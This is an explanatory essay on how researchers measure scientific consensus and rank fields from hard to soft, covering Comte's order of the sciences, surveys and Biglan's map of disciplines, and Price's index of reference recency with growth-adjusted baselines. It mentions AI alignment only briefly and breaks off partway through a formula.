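# Measuring scientific consensus: the indicators used to rank fields from hard to soft, and what they can say about AI alignment

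## Comte's order of the sciences and the idea of a hard science

Scientific consensus is the degree to which researchers in a field agree on its theories, its methods and the worth of new results. Fields seem to differ a good deal in their level of consensus. Since the 1960s, sociologists and bibliometricians (who study research by counting publications and citations) have looked for countable signs of consensus and used them to rank fields from "hard" (high consensus) to "soft" (low consensus). The ranking they test most often runs from the physical sciences through biology to the social sciences. *Scientific Creativity*, a 2021 review, gives the usual modern order: physics, chemistry, biology, psychology, sociology. Newer fields have no agreed place in it. AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, is too young to appear in any of the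 classic rankings.

The hierarchy hypothesis is the claim that consensus falls steadily along this line as the subjects of the sciences grow more complex. It goes back to Auguste Comte (1798–1857), the French philosopher who founded positivism and popularised the word "sociology". Comte never measured consensus, but the people who did so much later adopted his order, along with some ambiguities that still make their results hard to interpret.

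### Comte's ladder

Comte set out his order of the sciences in lectures that he published in six volumes between 1830 and 1842. The order is mathematics, astronomy, physics, chemistry, physiology (later biology) and social physics (later sociology). *The Positive Philosophy of Auguste Comte*, Harriet Martineau's English version of the lectures, explains that the phenomena become less general and more complex from each science to the next. Comte regarded generality and simplicity as nearly the same property, because whatever happens in the greatest number of cases must depend least on the circumstances of any particular case. Gravitation, for example, acts on planets, falling stones and human bodies, while the influence of one generation on the next acts only in societies.

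Each science in Comte's order also depends on the ones below it, but not on the ones above. Every chemical reaction is subject to weight, heat and electricity, but also has something of its own that physics does not cover. Comte thought that chemical phenomena do not influence mechanical ones in return. Similarly, the physiology of individuals affects every social event, and the effect of individuals on each other modifies that influence. He concluded that a chemist needs some physics and astronomy, and that a student of society needs a general knowledge of all the sciences below.

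This is a weaker claim than reduction, the view that the laws of one science follow from the laws of another. Comte thought the hope of explaining everything by a single law was illusory. The astronomer Laplace had suggested that chemical effects might be due to gravitational attraction at the scale of atoms. Comte replied that even if someone proved this, it would be so hard to apply that chemistry and astronomy would have to stay separate.

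Comte's ladder leaves out two fields that later rankings always try to place. Economics (then "political economy") has no place of its own because Comte wanted a single science of society. He also rejected psychology, at least in the form of introspection. He argued that a mind cannot watch its own reasoning, because it would have to stop reasoning to watch, and then there would be nothing to see. He added that after two thousand years psychology's followers had not agreed on a single proposition, and that their schools were "still disputing about the very elements of their doctrine". This argument from low consensus is close to the ones sociologists would make 130 years later. Garry Trompf notes in *Comte's classification of the sciences* (2023), an encyclopedia entry published by the International Society for Knowledge Organization, that geology is missing too. Comte counted it, with zoology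 and botany, among the "concrete" sciences, which apply general laws to particular existing things, and he included only abstract sciences in the ladder.

Comte, however, judged the perfection of a science by how precise its knowledge was and how well its parts fit together, not by how much people agreed. He also warned against confusing precision with certainty. It is certain but imprecise to say that every man will die, while the claim that the angles of a triangle add up to three right angles is precise but absurd. In his scheme, sociology would therefore be less exact than astronomy but no less certain. The modern hypothesis replaces precision with consensus, which is a different measure because people can agree completely on a vague statement and disagree about an exact one.

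### Two explanations in one scheme

Comte also proposed a law of three stages, according to which every branch of knowledge develops in the same order. In the theological stage, people explain events by the will of supernatural beings. In the metaphysical stage, abstract entities replace the gods. In the positive stage, investigators stop asking about ultimate causes and look for regular relations among phenomena. His example of the positive stage was Joseph Fourier, who found precise laws for the behaviour of heat without asking what heat is. Comte took the outline of this law from his former employer, the social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon, who had already described sciences as passing from a conjectural phase through a mixed one to a positive one.

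The branches pass through the stages at different times. A kind of knowledge becomes positive "early in proportion to its generality, simplicity, and independence of other departments", so astronomy became positive first, then physics, chemistry and physiology. Social physics had not yet become positive when Comte was writing, and he meant to make it so himself.

Comte's system gives two reasons why sociology, which he placed at the top of his hierarchy, should be the least developed of the sciences. Its subject is the most complicated, and it started last, which Comte saw as a consequence of that complexity. The two reasons lead to different predictions. If sociology lags only because it is young, its researchers should agree more as the decades pass and eventually resemble the physicists of an earlier period. If complexity itself limits agreement, a sociology as old as physics would still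 lag behind it. A ranking of fields at a single date cannot separate the effects of age and complexity, because on Comte's account the simplest sciences are also the oldest.

Comte also noted, almost in passing, that the most general phenomena are the furthest from ordinary human life and that people study them more calmly. On that view, part of the disagreement among social scientists would come from their stake in the answers, a separate cause from the youth of their field or the complexity of its subject.

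### What became of the ladder

Comte's contemporaries accepted his idea of ordering the sciences more readily than his account of their history. *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Fanelli, 2010) credits William Whewell, the English historian and philosopher of science, with similar ideas about how the sciences differ. But Whewell rejected Comte's claim that science moves from a metaphysical to a positive stage, because he thought it contradicted the historical facts. Herbert Spencer, the English evolutionary philosopher, proposed a rival order that, according to Trompf, put psychology between biology and sociology. Most rankings since then have kept psychology there.

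Positivism spread widely in the later nineteenth century but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2009), was almost completely forgotten in the twentieth, when neopositivism eclipsed it. The neopositivists, centred on the Vienna Circle of the 1920s and 1930s, launched a unity-of-science movement that aimed at a common language for all the sciences. In 1958 two of the movement's heirs, the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam, went further than Comte had been willing to go. They described six levels, from elementary particles to social groups, and proposed as a working hypothesis that scientists would eventually reduce each level to the one below it.

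Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, answered them in 1974 in a paper on the "special sciences", meaning every science other than basic physics. He argued that reducing economics to physics requires laws that match each economic kind with a physical kind. But monetary exchange can involve handing over coins, signing cheques or passing strings of shells, and these events share no physical property that would figure in a law of physics. Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, could therefore be a law of economics even if it can't be reduced to a physical law. Fodor was not writing about consensus, and a gradient of consensus could exist even if he is right, but his argument weakens one reason for expecting it. If economics can have laws that do not derive from physics, economists do not logically have to wait for the sciences below theirs before agreeing on those laws.

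Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian, supplied the vocabulary that most later measurers use. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), a paradigm in the narrow sense is a concrete scientific achievement that a community accepts as a model for further work, such as Newton's mechanics. In the wider sense, it is the whole set of theories, methods and standards that comes with that achievement. Researchers who share a paradigm work on the problems it leaves open instead of rearguing the foundations, and they can tell fairly quickly whether someone has solved one. In a pre-paradigm field, such as the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century, several schools compete, each starting from first principles and choosing its own facts to explain. Kuhn wrote that the contrast struck him during a year among social scientists, who disagreed openly about which problems and methods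 were legitimate. He left open which parts of social science had yet acquired a paradigm. Paradigm development, the extent to which a field shares one set of theories, methods and model problems, has since been a near-synonym for consensus. The term keeps Comte's ambiguity, because "pre-paradigm" suggests a stage that a field will leave.

### Hardness becomes something to count

*Hard science, soft science* (Shapin, 2022) traces the modern use of "hard" and "soft" to the mid-twentieth-century United States. The earliest clear case Shapin found is a 1945 speech by Gano Dunn, an industrial engineer. Dunn called the mathematical, physical and biological sciences hard because they predict exactly, and called anthropology, psychology, sociology, economics and history soft because they do not. The terms were rare before about 1960 and became common soon after, often in arguments about who should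 get research money.

Shapin found very little agreement on what they meant. Different speakers meant experiment, quantification, precision, reproducibility, objectivity, speed of progress or consensus. Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, read the same history more hopefully and wrote that all definitions seem to converge on consensus. Given Shapin's material, that looks more like a choice of definition than a finding, since Dunn, for one, was talking about prediction. The choice is still reasonable, because scholars who share theories, facts and methods should agree more easily on which new results matter, and that agreement should show in what they publish.

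Norman Storer was the first sociologist to give the distinction sustained attention, in a talk to American medical librarians in 1966. *The Hard Sciences and the Soft* (Storer, 1967) starts from the premise that scientists want accurate recognition from colleagues for their work. The more rigorously a field organises its knowledge, the more easily its members can award that recognition fairly. In his view, mathematics does most of this organising, because it connects results so tightly that colleagues soon notice an error or an irrelevance. Where results are loosely connected, colleagues also judge a paper by its style, its bearing on practical problems and how surprising it is. For Storer, hardness is therefore the tight integration of knowledge, which produces agreement. He thought it also made working life colder, because colleagues in a hard science can hurt each other by proving each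 other wrong.

According to Shapin, Storer then counted tables and other marks of quantification in published papers, and checked whether the papers gave authors' first names in full or only as initials. He took initials as a sign of impersonality. He classed journals of physics, chemistry and biochemistry as hard, those of botany, zoology and economics as "medium-hard", and those of sociology, psychology and political science as soft. The hard journals mostly used initials, while the soft ones mostly used full first names. Storer saw a continuum in his counts, and he expected the softer fields to become harder over the long run.

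This is a weak test of the hierarchy. Storer took the hard and soft labels from common speech and then showed that the groups differed, so the counts could confirm a field's reputation but could hardly have overturned it. The use of initials is also a matter of house style, which an editor can change without affecting how much researchers in the field agree. The lasting contribution was the procedure of picking a visible feature of papers, arguing that it follows from consensus, and comparing fields on it.

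The sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton gave the procedure a better theoretical basis in an essay that Merton reprinted in 1973. They used the term "codification" for condensing a field's findings into compact, connected theory. Newcomers to a codified field learn a few general principles and derive the particulars from them, while newcomers to an uncodified field must absorb a mass of separate facts and minor theories, and long experience counts for more. Comte had already described this process without naming it. He wrote that geometers in antiquity learned the subject by reading Archimedes and Apollonius in the original, whereas modern geometers usually finish their education without reading any original work older than the latest discoveries, because later mathematicians have reorganized everything into a system.

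Codification suggests things to count that are less arbitrary than initials. If theory has absorbed the old papers, authors no longer need to cite them, so the references in a codified field should be recent. Price's index measures this as the percentage of references no more than five years old. A high index doesn't prove that a field is codified, however, because authors may also stop citing old papers when the field's interests change or when it grows so fast that most of its papers are new.

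### Consensus and its indicators

Nobody can directly observe consensus, which consists of what thousands of researchers believe and how they would judge each other's work. An indicator is something countable that stands in for consensus, and every indicator needs an assumption to connect the two. Storer had to assume that people who share rigorous standards write impersonally. Anyone who counts recent references has to assume that old papers drop out of reference lists because theory has absorbed them. When a count differs between two fields, the cause may be consensus or anything else that affects the count, such as editorial custom, growth, or the length of a typical paper. *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* (2021) reports similar problems with disagreement, which is hard to define and measure and which few people have tried to quantify.

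One response is to collect many indicators and see whether they rank fields similarly. This helps only to the extent that the indicators' weaknesses are independent. Five counts that all rise with a field's growth rate provide about as much evidence as one. A field's members may agree because they have good evidence or because those who disagreed have left, so even a reliable measure of consensus doesn't show that the field is right.

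### What the data could show

With these cautions, we can at least use measurement to choose between rival predictions. Fanelli and Glänzel contrast the hierarchy with the view, which they attribute to post-positivist thinkers, that disciplines are an unordered product of history and culture. The everyday division of science into two kinds, natural and social, falls between these views. Dunn's 1945 list is a clear example, and it places biology firmly among the hard sciences. The table shows what each view implies for the level of consensus.

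| View | Physical compared with biological | Biological compared with social |
|---|---|---|
| Steady order | Physical higher | Biological higher |
| Natural–social split | About equal | Biological higher |
| No order | No consistent difference | No consistent difference |

A large gap in consensus between physics and sociology, however well measured, cannot show whether the sciences form a steady order or split into two groups, because both views put physics on top. If biologists agree about as much as physicists do, the sciences divide into natural and social rather than forming a steady order, but if biologists fall clearly between physicists and sociologists, that supports a steady order. The third possibility, that there is no order, is the hardest to establish, because a poor indicator will also show no pattern.

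The result depends a good deal on which biologists are sampled. Storer put biochemistry with physics, and botany and zoology a step lower with economics. A sample heavy in biochemistry would pull the biological average up towards physics and favour the split. An even mixture could wrongly suggest a ladder. If biochemists agreed as much as physicists, and zoologists no more than sociologists, the average for biology would fall in the middle even though no single biological field did. Distinguishing a ladder from a split that runs through biology requires figures for the individual fields as well as for the three large groups.

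## Asking scholars how far their field agrees

The most direct way to measure consensus is to ask researchers about it. In a survey published in 1972, Janice Lodahl and Gerald Gordon questioned professors and department chairs in physics, chemistry, sociology and political science. Each respondent ranked seven fields (those four plus biology, economics and psychology) by the "amount of consensus over paradigms (law, theory, and methodology)". Pfeffer (1993), an organisation theorist at Stanford, reports in his review *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science* that the respondents largely agreed on the order. They ranked the physical sciences high and political science last.

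Lodahl and Gordon asked people to rank fields they did not work in. They surveyed no biologists, economists or psychologists, so only outsiders ranked those three fields.

The survey also asked about teaching. Social scientists reported less agreement than physical scientists about the content of courses, including survey courses, and the requirements for a graduate degree. This is better evidence than the ranking, because professors who have argued over a curriculum know at first hand whether their colleagues agree. But it is still evidence about teaching, and a department can agree to give each rival school of thought a week on the syllabus without agreeing on which is right. Lodahl and Gordon also found that scientists in the high-ranked fields wanted and used more graduate assistants. That fits the idea that work is easier to delegate when everyone accepts the methods, though laboratory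 work may just need more people.

### Biglan's map of the disciplines

Anthony Biglan used a less direct method in 1973. He asked 222 scholars at a large public university and a small liberal arts college how similar academic subjects were, then used non-metric multidimensional scaling to turn their judgements into a map.

Each subject starts as a point in an arbitrary position. A computer program moves the points until the pairs that people judged most alike lie closest together and the pairs they judged least alike lie furthest apart. "Non-metric" means that only the order of the similarities counts, not their size. The usual measure of misfit is called stress:

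stress = √[ Σ(d − d̂)² / Σd² ]

Here d is the distance between two subjects on the map, d̂ is the closest value to d that would put all the pairs in the right order, and the sums run over all pairs. A stress of zero means the order is perfect. Adding dimensions never worsens the best possible fit, so the researcher stops when the improvement becomes small.

Biglan found three dimensions that the two institutions had in common. The map does not come with labels on its axes, so he had to interpret them:

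- Hard/soft: how far a field has an agreed set of problems and accepted methods for studying them.
- Pure/applied: how much a field is concerned with practical use.
- Life/non-life: whether a field studies living things.

Smart and Elton (1982), in *Validation of the Biglan Model*, reprint the resulting groups.

| | Hard, non-life | Hard, life | Soft, non-life | Soft, life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
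| Pure | Astronomy, chemistry, geology, mathematics, physics | Botany, entomology, microbiology, physiology, zoology | English, history, philosophy, communications | Anthropology, political science, psychology, sociology |
| Applied | Ceramic, civil and mechanical engineering, computer science | Agronomy, dairy science, horticulture, agricultural economics | Accounting, finance, economics | Educational administration; secondary, special and vocational education |

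Biology is classed as hard, like physics, but differs from it on the life/non-life axis. This looks more like a split between natural and social sciences than a gradual order from hard to soft. However, the table divides a continuous scale into two categories, so it can't show whether botany falls halfway between physics and sociology.

The link to consensus is also Biglan's interpretation. His respondents judged how similar fields were, and a map of similarities might separate physics from history because physicists use more mathematics. Agricultural economics is on the hard side of the map, near dairy science, while economics is on the soft side, near accounting. It seems unlikely that agricultural economists agree with each other so much more than other economists do. The respondents may have been thinking of the agriculture faculty.

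### What the validation studies tested

Many researchers have since checked whether professors in Biglan's groups differ in other ways. Creswell and Bean (1981), in *Research output, socialization, and the Biglan model*, counted seven validations of the model. They studied publications and research funding, and found that scholars in hard fields mostly published journal articles, while those in soft fields mostly published books and monographs.

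Smart and Elton reduced 71 items from a national survey of American professors to four factors, using the answers of 14,311 people. They then drew 100 professors at research universities from each of Biglan's eight groups and applied discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of answers that best separate groups whose membership the researcher already knows. The combinations matched Biglan's three dimensions. Pure/applied accounted for 64% of the variation between groups and hard/soft for 31%.

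But the answers that separated hard fields from soft ones had little to do with agreement. Professors in hard fields were more conservative in their politics and their views on higher education, and they put less emphasis on developing their students' character.

*The Biglan Classification Revisited* (Stoecker, 1993) came closer to testing consensus. It analysed the answers of 1,188 professors to a 1984 Carnegie Foundation survey. The survey asked whether colleagues in their department had fundamental differences about the nature of the discipline, and whether they agreed with the statement "In my field, most people agree on the standards of good scholarship". Stoecker combined the two answers into one variable. If the hard/soft distinction is mainly about consensus, this variable should count heavily in separating hard fields from soft ones.

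Professors' reported agreement within their field had a weight of .259 on the hard/soft axis, compared with .711 for political conservatism and .435 for time spent on research. It had a larger weight, .636, on the life/non-life axis, where professors in non-life fields reported more agreement. Each weight measures what an answer adds once the others are in the equation, so overlapping answers can hide each other's importance. Even so, the result gives little support to reading Biglan's hard/soft axis as a scale of consensus.

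The hard/soft dimension accounted for the most variation in Stoecker's analysis, 52% compared with 29% for pure/applied. Smart and Elton had found that pure/applied accounted for more than hard/soft. The two studies used different questions, so the percentages probably reflect the questionnaires as well as the disciplines.

Economics was the only one of Stoecker's soft groups to land on the hard side of the axis, and it was the only field in its group. Political conservatism dominates that axis, so the position of economics may reflect economists' politics more than how far they agree.

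Stoecker also tried to place eight professional fields that Biglan had left out. Only nursing and dentistry had at least half their members in a single group, and the dentistry sample was ten people. The largest share of the art professors, 32%, fell in the group that contains physics and mathematics. The dimensions can separate the averages of large groups, but they are a poor guide to where a new field belongs.

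### Consensus as a source of money and power

Pfeffer was interested in what consensus does for a field. He reviewed evidence that physical science departments received more money than social science departments, both from their own universities and from outside, even after Lodahl and Gordon accounted for department size and quality. Lodahl and Gordon explained the gap by arguing that policymakers can be more certain of getting results from a developed science. Funding was also more concentrated in the physical sciences, where the most distinguished departments had three times as much as lower-rated ones, compared with one and a half times as much in the social sciences.

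In this account, consensus affects power as well as money. Professors who agree can act together when a university divides its budget. They also quarrel less, and Pfeffer cites studies in which heads of departments in high-consensus fields stayed in office longer. Personal connections matter more where standards are unclear. In less developed fields, grants from the US National Science Foundation depended more on having someone from one's own institution on the advisory board. Contrary to one prediction, a department's paradigm development had no significant effect on how fast its professors' pay advanced at the University of California.

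Pfeffer described a feedback loop in which money pays for more research, which develops the field further and attracts more money. The loop makes it hard to tell cause from effect, since respondents may rank physics highly because it is well funded. Pfeffer and his colleague William Moore partly addressed this problem in a study of budgets on two campuses of a large state university. They looked at changes over time to allow for differences in initial funding, and still found that more developed fields did better.

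Pfeffer's most contentious claim is that a field's consensus is partly imposed by a small elite, which takes over the journals and the best posts and then enforces its standards on everyone else. He pointed to the economists who complained when the president-elect, Bill Clinton, made Robert Reich an economic adviser in 1992, because Reich was a lawyer without a doctorate in economics. Pfeffer saw little evidence that economic behaviour is easier to predict than behaviour in organisations, yet economists agreed much more than organisation theorists did. He also thought that political science had become one of the more developed social sciences since the 1972 survey, after political scientists adopted methods and assumptions from economics. If he is right, a field can gain consensus without its subject becoming simpler, which counts against the hierarchy hypothesis. But his evidence for the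 rise of political science was his own judgement of the field's history rather than a repeat of the survey.

### Agreement that people perceive and agreement on propositions

Pfeffer noted that a survey may capture perceived rather than actual consensus, as when scholars are asked how much their field agrees. Researchers can measure actual consensus by asking scholars for their own answers to a disputed proposition and comparing the answers.

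Perceived agreement can be high even when a field is evenly divided on an important question. In a hypothetical field of 100 sleep researchers, half think dreaming helps memory and half think it doesn't. The two camps go to different conferences and rarely read each other's papers. When a survey asks whether most people in the field agree on the important questions, 90 say yes, because they are thinking of the colleagues they know. When it asks whether dreaming helps memory, 50 say yes and 50 say no. The chance that two random researchers give the same answer to that second question is 49 in 99, or just under 50%, the lowest possible for a yes-or-no question in a field of this size.

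Researchers can also underestimate how far their field agrees. If 95 of the 100 gave the same answer, two researchers picked at random would agree about 90% of the time. A loud dispute with the other five could still convince most researchers that the field was divided.

Professors may also misjudge real fields. They rank physics and sociology far apart, but *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* cites evidence that, when evaluating colleagues and research proposals, physicists agree with each other about as much as sociologists do.

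Polls of economists and surveys of alignment researchers generally use questions about specific propositions. This works well within one field but badly for ranking fields, because no proposition suits both physicists and sociologists. The result also depends on which propositions the pollster picks. Physicists would look unanimous if asked about the conservation of energy and divided if asked how to interpret quantum mechanics. Researchers can instead ask scholars in every field the same question about how much people in their field agree, although a sociologist and a physicist may have very different ideas of what counts as "most people agree".

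For some purposes, perceived agreement may be a better measure than actual agreement. A dean dividing a budget is likely to be swayed by how united the physicists appear, since deans don't survey them about their theories.

### Whether the ratings only record reputation

One objection to all these ratings is that respondents were repeating the common view of hard and soft sciences. The labels were already common when Lodahl and Gordon published. A chemist who had never opened a political science journal could still rank political science last. If respondents ranked fields this way, their good agreement would show only that academics share the same prejudices.

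Defenders of the ratings usually reply that they correlate with things the raters were unlikely to have seen. Gerald Salancik, Barry Staw and Louis Pondy reasoned in 1980 that scholars who share a vocabulary need fewer words to explain themselves, and that a department needs some agreement before it can make one course a prerequisite for the next. They and later researchers therefore counted the words in dissertation abstracts, the pages in dissertations and the courses in a department's longest chain of prerequisites. Pfeffer reports that a scale built from these indicators correlated above .8 with the survey results for Lodahl and Gordon's seven fields. That is a strong correlation, but it is based on very few fields. If we treat them as a random sample, a correlation of .8 has a 95% confidence interval from about .1 to .97.

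The hard/soft distinction also appears in other measures. McGrath, in *Multidimensional Mapping of Book Circulation in a University Library*, scaled the loans of forty academic departments much as Biglan had scaled judgements. One dimension was clearly hard/soft, another was possibly pure/applied, and McGrath could not readily interpret a third. Students' ratings of their teachers differ mainly between hard and soft fields, according to *Characteristics of academic areas and students' evaluation of instruction*. Papers in soft fields report support for their hypotheses more often than papers in hard fields, although this rise from physical to social sciences does not appear among applied fields.

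Lee (2010), in *Disciplinary, Institutional, and Individual Factors Influencing Faculty Teaching and Research Productivity*, grouped fields by how much their professors published and taught, and got four clusters that differ from Biglan's groups. This is only weak evidence against Biglan's ratings, because two fields can have equal consensus and very different teaching loads.

Together, these results make it unlikely that the ratings reflect only reputation, since people borrowing library books were not trying to rate fields. It is much less clear that the raters were noticing differences in consensus. Borrowing patterns show which subjects use the same books, but they are little evidence of whether the readers agree. Long chains of prerequisites are better evidence, because professors must agree on what students should learn first. But mathematics has to be taught in a certain order, so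 a department that teaches a lot of it will have long chains even if its researchers disagree about everything else.

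## Price's index: how recent a field's references are

Authors choose their references to support a paper and have no reason to rate their discipline while they do it. Measures that use reference lists are therefore less likely than surveys to record only a field's reputation. The best known of them is Price's index, which has a five-year cut-off. Wouters (1999), in *The Citation Culture*, a history of citation analysis, gives the formula:

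Price's index = 100 × (references published less than six years before the citing paper) / (all references)

Suppose a paper from 2020 cites ten works, published in 2020, 2019, 2018, 2018, 2016, 2015, 2012, 2005, 1998 and 1971. Six of them date from 2015 or later, so the index is 60%. A researcher who took "the last five years" to mean 2016 to 2020 would exclude the 2015 work and get 50%, so two published values are comparable only if both researchers used the same cutoff.

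Price's index can be calculated for a journal or a field in two ways. Derek de Solla Price, the historian of science who invented the index, pooled all the references of a given year and took the percentage of the total. Moed (1989), in *Bibliometric measurement of research performance and Price's theory of differences*, instead calculated the index for each paper and averaged the results. The results can differ a lot because pooling gives more weight to papers with long reference lists, such as reviews. If one paper has 10 references, 8 of them recent, and another has 40, 10 of them recent, Price's method gives 18 out of 50, or 36%, while Moed's gives the average of 80% and 25%, or 52.5%.

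### The research front

The idea behind the index comes from a study of citation networks that Price published in 1965. *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, the 1986 edition of his best-known book, describes that study as probably his most important contribution to information science. Price used the Science Citation Index, a database that lists the papers citing each earlier one. He found that among older works, the number of citations halved for every 13.5 years he went back, which he took to reflect the growth of the literature. Papers less than about 15 years old got more citations than this pattern predicted. The excess was greatest for papers two and a half years old, which were cited at about six times the ordinary rate. Price called this the immediacy effect and thought it accounted for about 30% of all citations.

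Price concluded that new scientific papers mostly build on a small group of recent ones, the research front, and that this distinguishes science from other scholarship. One of his examples was a complete set of 200 papers on N-rays, a type of radiation that physicists reported around 1904 but that turned out not to exist. About half their references were to the few dozen papers that came just before, and the rest were scattered across the earlier literature. The example supports his account of how a specialty grows, but it also shows that researchers can build quickly on each other's work even when all of it is wrong.

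In 1970 Price used the idea to compare fields. *Science and its significant other* (Franssen and Wouters, 2017), a review of how bibliometricians have portrayed the humanities, describes his reasoning. Price started from James Conant's suggestion that scholarship divides into cumulative and non-cumulative kinds. The humanities also grow, perhaps almost as fast as the sciences, and have their own specialties and fashions. But Price thought they lack a tightly integrated structure in which new results rest on the ones just before them. Physicists can treat last year's results as settled enough to build on, and they learn as much from exchanges with their peers as from older knowledge. Scholars in the humanities have to absorb everything that came before, and then return to the same sort of questions. Price compared this to the difference between growing from the skin and growing from the body.

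He calculated the index for 162 journals. The table combines the results that Wouters reports with Price's estimates for two extreme cases.

| Literature | Price's index |
|---|---|
| Estimate for a field that is all research front | 75–80% |
| Physics and biochemistry | 60–70% |
| Social sciences | about 42% |
| Estimate for a field with no immediacy effect | 22–39% |
| Humanities | 10–30% |

Price thought his most important finding was that the order matched what people intuitively regard as hard science, soft science and non-science. The social sciences are only just above the range for a field with no immediacy effect. The lowest values in the humanities are below that range, which means that authors there prefer older works to recent ones. Price's figures put biochemistry level with physics, as Storer had done, but don't show where the rest of biology falls.

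Zuckerman and Merton soon took Price's data, added some of their own, and treated the result as a measure of codification. The same percentages were now used to measure hardness, cumulation and codification, though nobody had shown that these are the same thing. Librarians also used the index to describe the literatures they had to buy. Franssen and Wouters quote a 1972 study of English history by Jones, Chapman and Woods, who read Price as setting fixed boundaries, with hard sciences above about 42%, soft sciences from 21% to 42%, and non-sciences below 21%. They classed English history as a non-science and thought this would surprise nobody. On this scale, the average social science in Price's own data is on the border between soft and hard science.

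### How much recency comes from growth

Even authors who picked their references at random would cite many recent papers, because a growing literature contains a lot of them. Price therefore gave a range of 22–39% for a field with no immediacy effect.

Suppose that the number of papers published each year grows by a fraction r, and has done so for a long time. The total stock of papers then grows at the same rate. If the stock is S today, it was S/(1 + r)⁵ five years ago, and everything else has appeared since. The share of the stock that is no more than five years old is therefore

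[S − S(1 + r)⁻⁵] / S = 1 − (1 + r)⁻⁵

If authors are equally likely to cite any past paper, this share is also the expected value of the index. At 5% growth, it is 1 − 1/1.05⁵, or about 22%. At 30% growth, it is 1 − 1/1.3⁵, or about 73%.

| Growth per year | Time for the literature to double | Expected index with random citing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 9% |
| 5% | 14 years | 22% |
| 10% | 7 years | 38% |
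| 20% | 4 years | 60% |
| 30% | 3 years | 73% |

Price's range corresponds to growth of about 5% to 10% a year. Faster growth alone can produce very high values. Authors in a field growing at 20% a year could choose references at random and still match the lower end of Price's range for physics. At 30%, they would come close to his estimate for a field that is all research front.

This is why the observed index means little until we compare it with the baseline for the same field. Subtracting one from the other is a poor way to do it, because a field with a baseline of 73% can never be more than 27 points above it. It is better to ask how much more often authors cite a recent paper than an older one. If a share b of the literature is recent, and a share P of the references go to it, the answer is

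[P / (1 − P)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)]

Two fields can have the same index when one strongly prefers recent work and the other has no preference. In a field that grows at 5% a year, an index of 60% means that authors cite a recent paper more than five times as often as an older one. In a field that grows at 20% a year, the same index means that they cite the two about equally often.

Growth probably doesn't explain the whole gap that Price found between physics and the social sciences. If researchers cited papers at random, the physics index of 65% would require the literature to grow by about 23% a year, and the social science index of 42% would require about 11.5%. It is hard to believe that the physics literature doubled every three years or so for decades, given that Price put the doubling time for science as a whole at 13.5 years. If both literatures had grown at 5% a year, physicists would have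 cited a recent paper between six and seven times as often as an older one, and social scientists about two and a half times as often. How much of the gap growth does explain depends on how fast each field was growing.

The formula assumes steady growth over a long past, which no young field has had. In a field that is only ten years old and grows at 5% a year, 56% of the papers are less than five years old, compared with 22% in an old field growing at the same rate. Authors in a new field also cite older fields, however, which lowers the observed index. Publishing delays lower it too, because authors can't cite papers they haven't yet seen. Researchers with a good database can avoid assuming steady growth by measuring what share of a field's papers is recent and using that as the baseline. This is necessary in machine learning, where rapid growth makes the raw index especially misleading.

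Growth also complicates comparisons over time. If a literature's growth slows from 10% a year to 5%, its baseline eventually falls from 38% to 22%, and its references get older on average even if authors' habits don't change. The older references would then reflect slower growth and wouldn't imply that consensus had declined.

### Comparisons that allow for the size of the literature

In 1978, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Lorraine Dietrich corrected for this problem by controlling for the total size of each discipline's literature. They started from Zuckerman and Merton's idea that codified sciences should have a high index. Franssen and Wouters report that the three found little difference between the natural and social sciences. Journals in the same field differed from each other more than the fields did. Only the two English literature journals stood out, with very low values.

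The three concluded that the immediacy effect may distinguish scientific literature from other kinds, even if it can't distinguish highly codified sciences from less codified ones. This counts against the hierarchy hypothesis, which is about differences among the sciences, and it fits the index's weak performance in Fanelli and Glänzel's later comparison of twelve disciplines. The contrast with the humanities looks safer, but it rests on only two journals, and journals in the same field were found to vary widely.

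That variation is a problem for any ranking that samples only a few journals. If two physics journals had indices of 45% and 75%, and two sociology journals had 35% and 65%, physics would be ahead on average, by 60% to 50%. But a researcher who picked one journal from each field at random would find sociology ahead one time in four.

Cozzens (1985), however, reviewed later research in *Using the archive* and concluded that it corroborated Price's observations on referencing. She recommended wider use of his concepts to describe and compare how knowledge grows in different sciences. Her account of his theory also suggests why two journals in one field might differ so much. Price thought the essential processes took place in small groups of scientists with a shared intellectual focus. A discipline contains many such groups, and his theory doesn't require them all to cite in the same way. But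 relying on this point to defend Price makes it harder to justify giving physics or sociology a single figure.

Moed found a similar problem within the natural sciences, where the index varied significantly between subfields. According to Wouters, Moed also suggested that a high index goes with high citation scores. This may have little to do with agreement, because analysts often count the citations a paper gets in its first few years, and papers in fields that cite recent work will collect more of them in that time.

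Mathematics does not fit the codification argument well. In his 1965 study, Price cited a tentative finding by R. E. Burton and R. W. Kebler that the literatures of mathematics, geology and botany age slowly, those of physics and several branches of engineering age fast, and those of chemistry and physiology fall in between. Comte used geometry as his example of a subject whose students can skip the original works. If recent references were simply a sign of codification, mathematicians should therefore have some of the most recent reference lists. One likely reason they cite older work is that a proof remains usable for as long as anyone needs the theorem. Slow growth of the literature would also make their references older.

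The humanities have exceptions too. Zwaan and Nederhof, in a study described by Franssen and Wouters, found a much higher index in theoretical linguistics than in other humanities disciplines, and concluded that the field doesn't fit the humanistic stereotype. Theoretical linguistics also has a recognised set of core journals, which earlier writers had thought the humanities lacked.

The best support for Price's contrast may come from Heisey's comparison of two groups of scholars working on the Dead Sea Scrolls. Biblical archaeologists cited much younger works than biblical critics did, and more journal articles. The archaeologists' papers were concentrated in the first years after the discovery. Heisey argued that the archaeologists had a research front that ended once they had solved the most important puzzles, while the critics kept publishing because they had new perspectives to work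 from. Because both groups studied the same scrolls, the difference can't be due to the age or fame of the object. Growth could still explain it, since a burst of papers after a discovery gives authors plenty of recent work to cite.

### Why not just use the average age?

The five-year limit is arbitrary, and the mean or median age of a field's references might work just as well. *Price index and its relation to the mean and median reference age* (Egghe, 1997) showed that this depends on how the references are distributed by age.

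In the simplest model, the number of references falls by a constant percentage with each additional year of age. Egghe proved that the index is then a function of the mean age, and also of the median age, so any one of the three figures determines the other two. In a continuous version of this model, with a mean reference age of m years, the index is

1 − e^(−5/m)

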